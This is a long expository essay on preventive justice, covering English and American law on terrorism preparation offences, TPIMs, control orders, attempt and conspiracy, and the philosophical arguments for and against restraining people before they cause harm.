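# Preventive justice: how law restrains people before they do harm, and what limits it

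## What preventive justice is and how it differs from punishment

Preventive justice is the state's use of coercion against a person to stop harm before it happens. The term also covers the principles that should govern such coercion. Its instruments include laws against preparing to commit a crime, orders restricting where suspects may go and whom they may meet, detention of people whom officials judge dangerous, and controls on weapons, chemicals and other means of doing harm. Lawyers usually contrast it with punishment, which is imposed for a wrong already committed.

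English terrorism law has examples of all of these. Suppose the police hear that a man has talked about killing people in a crowd. He has bought a map and a railway timetable. He hasn't hurt anyone, and he may not have chosen a place or a day.

Prosecutors may already be able to charge him. Under section 5 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*, a person who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, is guilty of a crime once he engages in "any conduct in preparation for giving effect to his intention". The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and he need not have a particular attack in mind. This is a precursor offence, meaning a crime committed at an earlier stage than an attempt. The older law had only inchoate offences, which are crimes of moving towards another crime, such as attempt, conspiracy and incitement. The Act's official notes explain the gap that ministers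 wanted to fill: an attempt requires an act that is more than merely preparatory, a conspiracy requires an agreement, and both require a specific offence, so a man alone with a map has committed neither.

If a terrorism suspect cannot be prosecuted, the Home Secretary can restrict him under the *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011*. The order, known as a TPIM, is a civil preventive order, which imposes restrictions without a conviction but makes breaching them a crime. TPIMs replaced control orders.

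Police can also detain a suspect. Section 41 of the Terrorism Act 2000 allows a constable to arrest without a warrant anyone "whom he reasonably suspects to be a terrorist". Some states go further and use preventive detention, locking a person up for what he may do rather than for something a court has convicted him of doing. Officials can instead leave him free but restrict his means of doing harm, for example by freezing his money or refusing him a licence for chemicals.

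### Past acts and future risks

A criminal court punishes someone for a particular act. It requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the accused did it, and it fits the sentence to the blame. An official who acts to prevent harm has to judge what someone is likely to do, often on weaker evidence, and the reason for the measure lasts as long as the risk does. Preventive measures don't require blame, so health officers can quarantine a person with a contagious disease who has done nothing wrong.

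Preventive justice and punishment overlap. In his *Commentaries*, the eighteenth-century survey of English law, Blackstone pointed out that punishment is itself preventive, since it reforms the offender, disables him or deters others. He distinguished preventive measures by their grounds, because they rest on a "probable suspicion" that a crime is coming, when none has yet been committed. Section 5 combines punishment and prevention. The defendant gets a full criminal trial and a sentence, but the offence also helps investigators to stop an attack by arresting a suspect who is still preparing, as Lowe notes in *Preparation of Terrorist Acts*.

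The presumption of innocence is a rule of criminal trials. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and the accused need not prove anything. In the United States the rule is constitutional, and Harvard law professor Carol Steiker cites the Supreme Court's 1970 decision *In re Winship* for it in *The Limits of the Preventive State* (1998). Someone under a terrorism prevention and investigation measure (TPIM) faces no charge, so the presumption in its strict legal form does not protect them. They also have a practical problem, because an alibi can answer an accusation about a past act but not a prediction about what they will do.

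Below the criminal standard, lawyers work with several weaker ones.

| Standard of proof | What the decision-maker must conclude | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | The known facts suggest that it may be so | Arrest of a suspected terrorist in Britain; control orders |
| Reasonable belief | It is so, and there are rational grounds for thinking it | TPIMs from 2011 to 2015, and again since 2021 |
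| Balance of probabilities | It is more likely than not | Ordinary civil claims; TPIMs from 2015 to 2021 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | It is highly probable | Commitment to a mental hospital in the United States |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The court is sure | Criminal conviction |

The TPIM appears in two rows because Parliament has changed the standard of proof for imposing one. The *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011* required reasonable belief, which its official notes presented as a higher test than the suspicion that had sufficed for a control order. Parliament raised the test to the balance of probabilities in 2015, then returned it to reasonable belief in the Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Act 2021. Evidence that was too weak to restrict someone's freedom in 2018 might therefore have been enough in 2022.

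These TPIM tests all concern whether the man has been involved in terrorism-related activity in the past. A separate condition requires a forecast, because the minister must reasonably consider that the measures are necessary to protect the public from a risk of terrorism. The Act sets no numerical threshold for that risk.

Prevention tends to lower the standard of proof, and some arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the suspicion is correct, and suppose that acting against a harmless person is *k* times as bad as leaving a dangerous one alone. Acting then does less expected harm when (1 − *p*) × *k* is smaller than *p*, that is, when *p* is above *k*/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 10, as in the old maxim that ten guilty people should escape before one innocent suffers, the threshold is about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%, the balance of probabilities. If a missed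 attack is 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold falls to 1%, and of every hundred people who only just reach it, 99 would have done nothing. Courts do not use this formula, and it leaves out rights, but anyone who thinks mainly about the size of the possible disaster will be drawn to a low threshold.

### From sureties to control orders

English magistrates were restraining people on suspicion long before there was a police force. The *Justices of the Peace Act 1361* gave local justices the power to take "sufficient Surety" for good behaviour from people who were not "of good Fame". Lawyers call this binding over. In Blackstone's account, the suspect acknowledged a debt to the Crown, say £100, and one or more other people stood surety with him. The debt lapsed if he behaved for the set period; otherwise the Crown could sue all of them for the money. A private person could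 start the process by swearing that he feared death or injury and was not acting out of malice, and by showing good cause for his fear, such as that the suspect had threatened him or lain in wait for him. A suspect who failed to find sureties could go straight to gaol until he did.

Blackstone was proud of preventive justice, which he called "preferable in all respects to punishing justice". Punishment, he wrote, always came with harsh and disagreeable circumstances. A bond for good behaviour looks mild compared with hanging, which was often the alternative at the time.

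Blackstone conceded that the words "not of good fame" left a great deal to the magistrate's discretion. Under them, justices could bind over eavesdroppers, common drunkards, people who kept suspicious company, and "such as sleep in the day, and wake in the night". He recorded two limits. A justice who jailed someone for failing to find sureties had to state the cause with reasonable certainty, and the cause had to be a good one. Fresh suspicion could not forfeit the bond, because it would be harsh to punish a man "without the proof of any actual crime". Modern civil preventive orders have much the same design, restricting people on suspicion and punishing them only for a proven breach. The CPS's *Binding Over Orders* (2019), which is guidance for prosecutors, still recommends binding over for low-level disorder and still cites the 1361 Act.

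In the nineteenth century, modern police forces, the prison, the mental hospital and the home for juvenile delinquents gave governments far more preventive power than they had when they could only take a bond. According to Steiker, these institutions came too late for the Constitution to address them specifically. Its drafters knew what a government could do with criminal punishment and wrote detailed protections against it, but only broad clauses, such as the guarantee of due process, restrain the later preventive institutions.

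Preventive powers grew quickly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. That year Britain derogated from the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights, which means it formally suspended some of its duties under that right during an emergency (Home Office, background to the 2011 Act). Control orders followed in 2005 and the preparation offence in 2006. Australia's domestic intelligence agency gained the power to compulsorily question and detain people, including those not suspected of an offence. *Pre-crime and Counter-terrorism* (McCulloch and Pickering, 2009) describes that power alongside extended detention without charge, asset freezing, and new crimes of membership and association.

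### How scholars named the change

The scholarship began before 2001. Steiker coined the phrase "the preventive state" for a government that tries to identify and neutralise dangerous people before they commit crimes. Her examples from 1998 were pre-trial detention, registers of sex offenders, bans on gang loitering and the seizure of property on "probable cause". She complained that courts treated each practice in isolation.

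Steiker's main argument is that because the Constitution limits punishment so explicitly, a state has reason to relabel punishment as a civil measure. The person subjected to the measure has every reason to insist that it is really punishment, since he wins outright if a judge agrees. Both sides therefore argue over the label, and when courts decide that a measure is civil, they tend to conclude that nothing is wrong with it. Her example is *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), in which the Supreme Court upheld the indefinite confinement of certain sex offenders after their prison terms had ended. The justices split five to four on whether this was punishment. They gave only perfunctory attention to what else might limit a state that confines people without punishing them, although the Kansas court had decided the case on that ground.

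Lucia Zedner, an Oxford criminologist, gave the shift its best-known name, "pre-crime", in *Pre-crime and post-criminology?* (2007). She took the word from Philip K. Dick's 1956 story *The Minority Report*, in which police arrest future murderers because three mutants foresee the killings. Zedner contrasts a post-crime society, where the authorities respond to crime as a harm or wrong after it happens, with a pre-crime society, where they treat crime as a risk and act beforehand, and where companies sell security as a commodity. She immediately acknowledged that this dichotomy "oversimplifies".

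McCulloch and Pickering gave "pre-crime" something closer to a definition. They use it to cover substantial coercion based on suspicion, without charge, prosecution or conviction, and criminal laws that reach activities or associations at an earlier stage than attempt and conspiracy do. They exclude ordinary crime prevention because it addresses opportunities and social conditions and punishes nobody. They worry most about the use of intelligence, which is less reliable than evidence. Police have traditionally used it as background, but in a pre-crime system it can directly trigger detention or a control order.

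Zedner herself came to distrust the term "pre-crime". In *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, a short article for the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, she objected that it labels as crime something that has not happened and may never happen. Even in Dick's story the future is not fixed, since the "minority report" of the title records an alternative one. She argued that talk of pre-crime makes prediction sound easier than it is, and so makes powers that ought to face hard debate seem respectable. "Pre-punishment" is worse in her view, because it denies people the chance to choose to do right.

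As a remedy, she wants proof beyond reasonable doubt, before the state punishes anyone even for an attempt, that the person intended the crime and would have gone on to commit it. The law of attempts has never required proof that the person would have gone on. A gunman whom police seize as he takes aim is guilty whether or not he would have lost his nerve. Taken literally, her rule would undo much old and uncontroversial law along with the new.

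The most systematic treatment is *Preventive Justice* (2014), by Zedner and Andrew Ashworth, which grew out of a three-year study. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Preventive Justice Project* page describes the study's central paradox. Measures that governments defend in the name of security can undermine individuals' security against the state, which is an older kind of security. Ashworth and Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people, but they do not share Blackstone's preference for prevention over punishment. They argue that the state also has a duty of justice, which requires it to respect the rights of the people it restrains, and they propose principles and safeguards for each kind of preventive power. In a review, Carvalho (2015) admires the book but argues that its foundations are flawed because it takes its principles largely from the law of punishment,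 as though that law were sound and only prevention needed reform.

### Whether the shift is new

Finnane and Donkin (2013) argue in *Fighting Terror with Law?* that preventive restraint is older than much of this literature assumes. In 1800, after James Hadfield tried to kill George III and a jury acquitted him as insane, Parliament passed an Act that let magistrates confine people who showed "a derangement of mind" and a purpose of committing a crime. Similar laws spread to Ireland and Australia and filled the asylums. After one successful court challenge in the mid-1950s, English hospitals had to release more than 3,000 people. During the Second World War, Australia interned enemy aliens and, at the peak, held more than 3,500 others under "restriction orders", which Finnane and Donkin compare to control orders. The term "preventive justice" was itself in use by November 1850, when The Spectator's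 *Preventive Justice* defended a proposal to break up criminal gangs by using what the police already knew about them.

In 2005, Zedner feared that counter-terrorism measures would dilute the values of the ordinary criminal process. Finnane and Donkin reply that this gets the history backwards, since liberal states have always done much of their security work outside the criminal law. They add that critics who announce a new calamity each time risk being ignored when one is real.

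McCulloch and Pickering also see continuity, but they draw the opposite conclusion from it, treating the long history of counter-terrorism powers as part of the case against them. They trace modern counter-terrorism to methods that French and British forces developed against independence movements in the colonies, and that Australia, Britain and the United States absorbed into domestic policing in the 1970s. Ashworth and Zedner's book, published seven years after "pre-crime", also rejects the idea that prevention is new in liberal states.

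The historians have the stronger case on detention and restriction orders. Their evidence is less relevant to the criminal law, because they chose their examples from outside it, and the criminal law did change. According to the government's notes in 2006, the law did not then cover preparatory acts, and the new offence carries a life sentence. McCulloch and Pickering make a similar point about crimes of association, which used to be minor matters for magistrates and now bring long prison terms.

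These powers are old, but it is still disputed whether one set of principles could govern them all, as Steiker and the Oxford project hoped. Law & Liberty's *The Preventive State* (2025), an essay on the American lawyer Alan Dershowitz, rejects a single "jurisprudential framework" and holds that good faith and common sense usually suffice. English justices had used that sort of discretion for four centuries by the time Blackstone wrote, and it was broad enough that he listed people who slept during the day among those they could bind over.

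## Arguments for coercing people before they do harm

The criminal law protects people largely by threatening to punish offenders, but the threat deters only some people. In *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, Greene describes three ways to respond to it. The willingly compliant would obey the law without the threat, the grudgingly compliant obey because of it, and the noncompliant break the law regardless. A suicide bomber is noncompliant, because the threat of prison can't deter someone who expects to die. Unless someone talks him out of the attack, the police can save his victims only by stopping him before he acts.

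Punishment also comes too late for some harms. A court can make a thief repay what he stole, but it cannot bring back someone who has been killed. Officials will want less certainty before they act when the possible loss is larger.

The main objection, which Zedner made to "pre-punishment", is that a sane adult who is planning a crime can still decide not to commit it, and the state should treat him as able to. The penal theorist Andreas von Hirsch complained of laws that treat people like "beasts in a circus", which must be restrained or conditioned because they cannot understand that harming others is wrong. The American scholar Michael Corrado turns the objection into a rule. As Law & Liberty reports it, the state may control responsible people by force only through punishment and the threat of it, however dangerous they are. He says this rule was central to American criminal justice until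 recently.

Corrado's rule leaves a gap. The state may imprison people who deserve it and confine people whose mental illness makes them dangerous and not responsible for what they do, an approach that Stephen Morse, an American law professor, calls "desert/disease jurisprudence". Neither category includes a sane person who is dangerous but has committed no crime or has already served his sentence. In *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy* (2011), Morse argues for leaving the gap open. He thinks detaining such people simply for the good it would do is coherent but politically and practically unacceptable, and he concedes that the public will be less safe if they are not detained. He regards the confinement of sex offenders after their sentences, which the Supreme Court allowed in *Hendricks*, as "blatantly punishment by other means".

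Paul Robinson, another American criminal lawyer, argued in *Punishing Dangerousness* (2001) that legislatures had already filled the gap without admitting it. "Three strikes" laws and sentencing guidelines add years for a criminal record, and Robinson considered much of that extra time preventive detention presented as punishment. He thought this made it harder both to punish justly and to prevent crime, because prisoners serve more time than they deserve and a judge who sets a term at trial has to guess how dangerous someone will be a decade later. He wanted sentences to last only as long as offenders deserve, and the state to justify any further detention openly and review it regularly.

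Ferzan (2011) argues in *Beyond Crime and Commitment* that the same pressure affects how crimes are defined. She says legislatures have created offences of preparation that deserve "only minimal, if any, punishment" in order to lock up dangerous people. Like Robinson, she would prefer an openly preventive power, but it needs a justification.

### The duty of security

Ashworth and Zedner start from the state's duty to protect people from harm. On this view, prevention is part of a liberal state's ordinary work, because people cannot use any other freedom without security. Marcus Hulme's University of York thesis, *Preventive Justice: Law, Theory and Practice* (2018), cites the criminologist Barbara Hudson's description of security as the one "unsubstitutable" good on which freedom depends.

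But the duty has no obvious limit. No state can make its people perfectly safe, so officials can always propose another measure. People may also feel unsafe when they aren't, and Hulme warns that public fear can tempt a government to use preventive powers where other methods would improve security more.

Ashworth and Zedner use the state's duty of justice to limit its duty of security, but they accept that the two conflict and that prevention usually takes priority. Carvalho doubts that appealing to liberty can correct this, because preventive measures get some of their legitimacy from the ideal of individual liberty. For example, a minister who puts a man under curfew can say that it makes the man's neighbours freer. The duty of security gives the state a reason to protect those neighbours, but it doesn't explain why this man should be restrained for their sake.

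### Extending self-defence

In *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence* (2014), Ferzan argues that a person can, by his own conduct, give up his right not to be stopped before he does harm. She compares two cases from the philosophy of self-defence. In one, a man points a gun at someone and says, "I am going to kill you." In the other, an enemy pushes a fat man down a well onto a person trapped at the bottom, who will be killed unless he disintegrates the falling man with a ray gun. Philosophers disagree about whether the trapped person may fire, because the falling man has done nothing. The gunman, however, has chosen to be a threat, so he can't complain if his victim shoots first, even though he might have missed or changed his mind.

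Ferzan applies this reasoning to the state, under two conditions. The person must intend to cause harm, or be willing to risk it without justification, and he must have done something to further that aim. She requires an act because a power to intervene on intentions alone would invite abuse. Officials still have to predict what he will do, but his own conduct entitles them to act on that prediction.

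The procedure Ferzan sketches is stricter than the British control order. A fact-finder would have to establish the guilty state of mind, the act, and a plan to complete the offence. Ferzan tentatively prefers proof beyond reasonable doubt to the control order's standard of reasonable suspicion. An agency would then supervise the person to prevent that particular crime, review the case at set times, and stop once he showed that he had given up the plan. The restrictions could resemble those of a control order, which covered a suspect's work, movements, possessions and company.

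The gunman's victim has seconds to act, while the police may have months to stop a plotter, who could give up in that time. Ferzan accepts that this difference may change which measures are permissible, but she insists that the plotter has still lost his right to complain of being stopped. Her reply supports supervising him or seizing a weapon better than it supports long detention, because defensive force has to be necessary even against a gunman, and if the police can safely watch a plotter, they will rarely need to lock him up.

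Ashworth has a different worry, that governments use civil orders to get around the presumption of innocence. Ferzan finds two complaints in this. She rejects the first, that only a criminal trial may decide whether someone has done wrong. American prosecutors sometimes leave a securities fraud to the civil regulator, and few people see an injustice in that. She has more sympathy for the second, that a civil hearing should offer the protections of a criminal one, which is why she requires a high standard of proof.

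That standard makes her scheme less useful for filling the gap than it first appears, at least in Britain, where prosecutors can already use the preparation offence in section 5 against most of the would-be terrorists she has in mind. The difference is that her scheme would supervise them until they abandoned the plan instead of imprisoning them.

### Status lost through crime

Walen (2011), in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, bases the justification on a crime the person has already committed. Everyone starts with a right to have the state presume that they will obey the law. Detaining someone for years because officials predict a crime denies them that presumption, and so fails to respect them as an autonomous person. But Walen argues that criminals can forfeit the presumption, just as they can forfeit their liberty. A just sentence could therefore include a period in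 which the offender loses the presumption and the state may detain him if he is dangerous.

A critic like Corrado would object that this punishes the offender twice, since the detention starts when he has finished the punishment he deserved. Walen replies that losing the presumption is itself part of the punishment, so a court must keep the loss in proportion to the crime. This answers the objection but limits the theory's use, because a man with a modest record may be very dangerous, yet his past crimes would justify only a short loss of the presumption. The theory also gives the state no power over an attacker with no record, and a suicide bomber may well have none.

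### The quarantine analogy

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso compare detaining dangerous offenders to quarantine, which confines people to protect the public even though they don't deserve it. Both doubt that people have the kind of free will that would make them deserve punishment, so they need a justification for detention that doesn't depend on blame.

The analogy also implies obligations. Health officers may confine only people who pose a serious threat, and should use the mildest measure that will contain it. Someone who loses his freedom for the safety of others, and not because of any fault, is owed compensation and decent conditions, which rules out an ordinary prison cell. The legal scholar Stuckenberg, whose view Ferzan reports, sets similar terms for reconciling detention with the presumption of innocence. Detention must not be penal, an innocent person must be equally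 subject to it, and the state must compensate anyone whom a court later acquits.

Many people who accept quarantine still object to preventive detention. In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (2019), Thomas Douglas asks whether they have good reason to object when the state detains offenders who have already served all the punishment they deserve. Some of the supposed differences between the two practices do not hold in every case. Critics say that labelling a person dangerous can make him dangerous, but quarantine can also infect a healthy person by confining him with infected people. Detention carries a moral stigma, as HIV has, and falls mainly on disadvantaged people, as tuberculosis does.

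Von Hirsch's complaint about circus animals is harder to answer, because people, unlike germs, can respond to reasons. Douglas looks for a version of it that condemns all preventive detention without also condemning harmless policies. Restraining people without reasoning with them can't be wrong in itself, since crash barriers between motorway lanes do that without insulting drivers. Expecting people to behave badly isn't always disrespectful either. If very rich people evade more tax, a tax office may watch them more closely. Officials can also reason with someone while detaining him, for instance by offering talking therapy.

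Douglas concludes only that preventive detention is not always worse than quarantine in some respect, and leaves open whether it usually is. There are reasons to think it usually is. An audit takes some of a rich man's time, while detention may take years of a prisoner's life, and that difference matters even if the two are equally respectful. Most quarantines also end when the incubation period passes or a test comes back clear. No laboratory test can show that a detained person no longer intends harm, so he may have no way to prove that he is safe.

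### Enemy criminal law

The German theorist Günther Jakobs gives the state much more freedom. He distinguishes criminal law for citizens, which punishes offenders to reaffirm the rules they broke, from criminal law for enemies, which fights a danger. Jakobs argues that a committed terrorist has permanently turned away from the legal order and, because he offers no assurance that he will obey the law, cannot expect the state to treat him fully as a person under it. In his view, the state may intervene early, punish preparation heavily and cut back the terrorist's procedural rights.

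Critics charge that this strips people of citizenship. Officials also need a fair procedure to find out who the enemies are, but the theory denies that procedure to anyone they suspect of being one. German constitutional law protects human dignity without exception, so even a convicted terrorist cannot forfeit it. Jakobs has partly defended his theory as a description of rules that German law already contained. He said it was better to separate them under an honest name than to let them spread through the ordinary criminal law. That may be a reason to identify the rules, but it doesn't justify them. Hulme mentions the simpler option of prosecuting terrorists under existing criminal law for the harm they do and treating the ideological motive as an aggravating factor.

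Jakobs and Ferzan both say that a dangerous person forfeits something, but they differ greatly on what. In Ferzan's account, someone plotting a crime loses the right to complain about measures aimed at that one crime, and regains it when he drops the plan. In Jakobs's account, an enemy loses his standing, and it is much less clear how he could regain it.

### Blame for later choices

A legislature that makes early conduct a crime blames people as well as restraining them. Von Hirsch asked when it is fair to blame someone for a "remote" harm, one that will happen only if he or another person makes a further choice. He and A. P. Simester developed the rule that responsibility for a choice normally lies with the person who makes it. Under this rule, a lawmaker can fairly blame me for what you do later only if I involved myself in your choice, for example by encouraging it or knowingly helping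 with it. Making it easier or being able to foresee it is not enough. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to a stranger is therefore not answerable if the stranger stabs someone, even though a few kitchen knives are used that way. The shopkeeper is answerable if the customer told him what the knife was for.

If I have not yet decided to do wrong, the law should treat me as someone who can still decide against it, even though the later choice will be my own. Once I intend the crime and act on that intention, the later harm is my aim, and it is fair to blame me for the preparation. Under this rule, a legislature may punish people who possess explosives in order to kill, but not people who only possess something they might one day misuse. Ferzan makes a similar objection to possession offences, which also catch people who intend no crime or would have changed their minds.

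Von Hirsch's rule seems too strict for things as dangerous as nerve gas. No legislature would let people keep nerve gas until they formed a plan to use it. A general ban or a licensing scheme can deal with such things without accusing any owner of intending murder. It is then fair to punish an owner for breaking the ban, but not for the massacre they might have committed.

### Punishment before the crime

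The objection from choice is strong largely because officials may be wrong about what someone will do. In 1992 the philosopher Christopher New asked how much of the objection would remain if they knew. He imagined traffic police who know that a driver will speed tomorrow and write him a ticket today. *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment* (Greene, 2022) recounts that New expected most people to find this wrong and called their reaction "mere prejudice" about timing.

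In *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, Kaiserman changes the penalty from a ticket to a night in jail. Ben, a sheriff, knows that Algy will speed in the morning and that nobody will be able to punish him afterwards. He locks Algy up overnight and releases him, and Algy then speeds. Kaiserman stresses that this is not preventive detention, because Ben knows the offence will happen and so can't be trying to stop it.

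Saul Smilansky replied to New in 1994 that Ben is punishing an innocent man. He argued that Algy has a "window of moral opportunity" until he speeds, in which he can still choose not to, and that respect for Algy requires Ben to leave it open. New answered that if everyone knows what Algy will do, waiting is "no more than an empty gesture". Kaiserman sides with New and questions the assumption that people can deserve things only for what they have already done. For example, a soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission seems to deserve praise before he leaves, but if he backs out, many people would feel he never deserved it.

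Kaiserman concludes that prepunishment is not wrong in principle, although the conditions for it are unlikely ever to arise. The sheriff would have to know beyond reasonable doubt what Algy was going to do, and nobody knows that about a real suspect. Smilansky's window therefore matters a great deal in practice, even if New is right about the puzzle.

Writers on both sides long assumed that prepunishment would at least deter crime. Kaiserman's test of this assumption can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose the police could catch half of all murderers after the crime, another 20% only before it, and 30% never. If the state punishes only afterwards, a person contemplating murder faces a 50% chance of punishment. If it also prepunishes the 20%, the chance is 70%. But someone about to shoot who has not been punished knows that he is not one of the 20%, so his risk is 50 out of the remaining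 80, or 62.5%. That is still above 50%, but the police could get the same deterrent effect by sending letters to the 20% instead of punishing them, since anyone who received no letter could make the same calculation. Any deterrent benefit unique to prepunishment would have to come earlier, when the 70% risk gives people a reason not to drift towards crime and parents a reason to keep their children away from it.

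These arguments assume that ordinary punishment continues. Greene shows that replacing it with prepunishment would also penalize people whom an ordinary threat would have kept honest all their lives. In Greene's example, a company lets its staff collect their own wages from the vault on Fridays, and each Monday it fires anyone whom its reliable predictors expect to steal. An employee who is still there on Friday faces no punishment for stealing, so if only fear kept him honest, he would steal. The predictors foresee this, so on Monday the company fires everyone who would steal if they could get away with it.

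As a remedy, Greene suggests letting a prediction count only after a person has taken a "substantial step", such as buying a gun. Someone who doesn't trust himself can then avoid coercion by not buying one.

The law of attempts already has this requirement. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states borrow from, a person is guilty of an attempt if he intends a crime and takes a substantial step towards it, but he has a defence if he completely and voluntarily gives up. Greene imagines detectives who arrest John as he approaches his former wife's house with a gun. Like the police in *The Minority Report*, they act because they believe the suspect will kill unless they stop him. Prepunishment is already happening if the law punishes John for what he would have done and treats his intention and steps as evidence of it, but not if the intention and steps are themselves the crime.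 Greene thinks both readings are plausible. The rules on proof fit the second one better, because John has to prove that he gave up, while the prosecutor does not have to prove that he would have gone through with it.

### A buyer who has not decided

Suppose a man has bought chemicals that could make a bomb. He is angry enough to have thought about using them, but he hasn't made up his mind.

Ferzan would not let the state restrain him as a plotter. Her fact-finder must conclude both that he is taking an unjustified risk and that he plans to complete the offence. He is arguably taking such a risk by keeping the chemicals while he is tempted, but he has no plan. For similar reasons, he has not committed an attempt under the Model Penal Code, however suspicious the purchase, and von Hirsch would not blame him for a bombing he may never choose to carry out. New's argument does not apply to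 him either, since the police can hardly know beyond reasonable doubt what he will do before he has decided.

On Walen's view, the state may detain the man as dangerous only if a serious conviction has removed the presumption that he will obey the law. The chemicals would then be evidence that he is dangerous. Jakobs should count him as a citizen, because a man who is wavering has not permanently rejected the law, though officials would be making that judgement on suspicion.

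The quarantine analogy does allow the state to act, because it depends on the risk and not on what he has decided. Officials would have to start with the mildest measure that works, probably taking the chemicals and paying him for them, and could confine him only if no milder measure would work. Ashworth and Zedner's duty of security also gives the police a reason to investigate him and remove the danger, within the limits of his rights.

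If he decides tonight to build the bomb, he will meet Ferzan's first condition. But he bought the chemicals before he intended to build it, so the purchase did not further that intention, and the state may have to wait until he does something more.

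## Precursor offences: how criminal liability is moved back from the harm

Suppose the buyer does decide tonight to build his bomb. How soon English prosecutors can charge him depends on the offence they choose. For murder, they must prove that he caused a death and meant to kill or seriously injure someone. They can charge an attempt without a death, and a conspiracy once there is an agreement. A person acting alone can commit the crime of preparing a terrorist act. Offences of possession and membership apply even earlier, and some of them require no violent intention.

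| Offence | What the person must do | State of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted murder (England) | An act "more than merely preparatory" to the killing | Intent to kill | Life |
| Conspiracy to murder (England) | Agree on the killing with someone else | Intent that the killing should happen | Life |
| Preparing terrorist acts (UK, section 5) | Any preparatory conduct | Intent to commit terrorism or help someone else commit it | Life |
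| Possession for a terrorist purpose (UK, section 57) | Possess any article | A purpose connected with terrorism | 15 years |
| Collecting information (UK, section 58) | Collect, possess or view information likely to be useful to a terrorist | Knowledge of what kind of information it is | 15 years |
| Membership (UK, section 11) | Belong, or claim to belong, to a banned organisation | No violent intention needed | 14 years |
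| Material support (US) | Give a listed foreign group money, training or other help | Knowledge that the group is listed or engages in terrorism | 20 years, or life if someone dies |

The maximum penalties fall slowly as the conduct gets further from any harm. The law allows life imprisonment both for vague plans and for attacks that were nearly ready, though judges pass much shorter sentences for vague plans.

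### Attempt

Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person is guilty of an attempt if he intends to commit a crime and does something "more than merely preparatory" to committing it. For attempted murder he must intend to kill, although intent to cause serious injury is enough for murder itself.

*R v Geddes* (1996) shows how far a person can go in English law without committing an attempt. A teacher found a man who had no connection with the school in the boys' lavatories. The man ran off, leaving a rucksack containing a large kitchen knife, some rope and a roll of masking tape. The prosecution argued that he had been waiting to seize a boy, and a jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment. The Court of Appeal had little doubt about his intentions but quashed the conviction. Lord Bingham asked whether the man had "actually tried" to commit the crime or had only got ready and put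 himself in a position to commit it. The man had not approached or spoken to any pupil, so he had only got ready.

A few years earlier, the same court had quashed the attempted robbery conviction of a man whom police stopped about a yard from the door of a post office, carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note. It upheld the conviction of a man who climbed into his rival's car and pointed a loaded shotgun at him, although he still had to release the safety catch and pull the trigger.

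The American Model Penal Code treats conduct as an attempt at an earlier stage than English law does. It requires a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. Its examples include lying in wait, scouting the place, unlawfully entering a building where the crime is to happen, and carrying materials nearby that serve no lawful purpose there. The man in *Geddes* had arguably done all four, so an American jury could have convicted him. English judges look mainly at how much the defendant still had to do, while the Code's test depends more on how much he had already done and whether that confirms his intent.

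The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a general offence of criminal preparation in 2007 to deal with cases like *Geddes*, but dropped the idea two years later after consultation. English law still has no general offence of preparing a crime, and Parliament has created preparation offences only for particular kinds of crime.

### Conspiracy

In England, two people are guilty of conspiracy as soon as they agree to commit a crime and intend to carry it out. Neither has to buy a weapon or visit the target. The general federal conspiracy statute in the United States also requires an overt act by one of them, but that act can be as minor as a telephone call.

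Whether planning an attack is a crime can depend on whether the planner has an accomplice. The *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (2025), by Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, includes an example. In 2018 a court convicted two boys from Northallerton, in Yorkshire, of plotting to shoot pupils and teachers at their school when they were 14. They hero-worshipped the teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, and had drawn up a list of targets. Police found a rucksack filled with screws and flammable liquid at their hideout. Prosecutors did not treat the case as terrorism, and did not need to, because the boys had planned the attack together and could be charged with conspiracy. If one boy had written the same list alone and told nobody, he would not have been guilty of conspiracy,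 and on the reasoning in *Geddes* his actions would have fallen well short of an attempt.

Treating the pair differently makes some sense. An accomplice can supply skills or nerve that the first person lacks, and can make it harder for him to back out. By agreeing, the two have also shown each other that they are serious, which gives a court better evidence of intent than a private note. But a lone attacker can kill as many people as a pair, and he has no accomplice who might warn the police.

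### Preparation

Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 removes the need for an accomplice. Suppose the man in *Geddes* had wanted to take pupils hostage at knifepoint and threaten to kill them unless the government freed some prisoners. Prosecutors would not have to show that he had attempted this or gone near a school. Once he had formed the intention, buying the rope would be enough for the offence, and so, on Hall's reading, would writing down the plan. Police could then arrest him at home.

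However, they would have to prove that he intended an act of terrorism, which did not matter in the original case. If he had wanted to abduct a child for sexual reasons or out of a private grudge, section 5 would not apply, no matter how much he had prepared.

The Terrorism Act 2000 defines terrorism in three parts. A person must use or threaten action such as serious violence, serious damage to property, or serious disruption of an electronic system. They must intend it to influence a government or an international governmental body, or to intimidate at least part of the public. They must also aim to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. If the action involves guns or explosives, prosecutors don't have to prove the intent to influence or intimidate, an exception that Hall finds hard to justify.

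Each of these parts is broad. The cause can be new, incoherent or held by only one person, and Hall thinks it need not be the attacker's main reason for acting. A court does not always have to identify the cause. When Salih Khater drove at pedestrians, cyclists and police outside Parliament in 2018, the judge inferred a terrorist purpose from his choice of target and his imitation of earlier attackers, without naming any cause.

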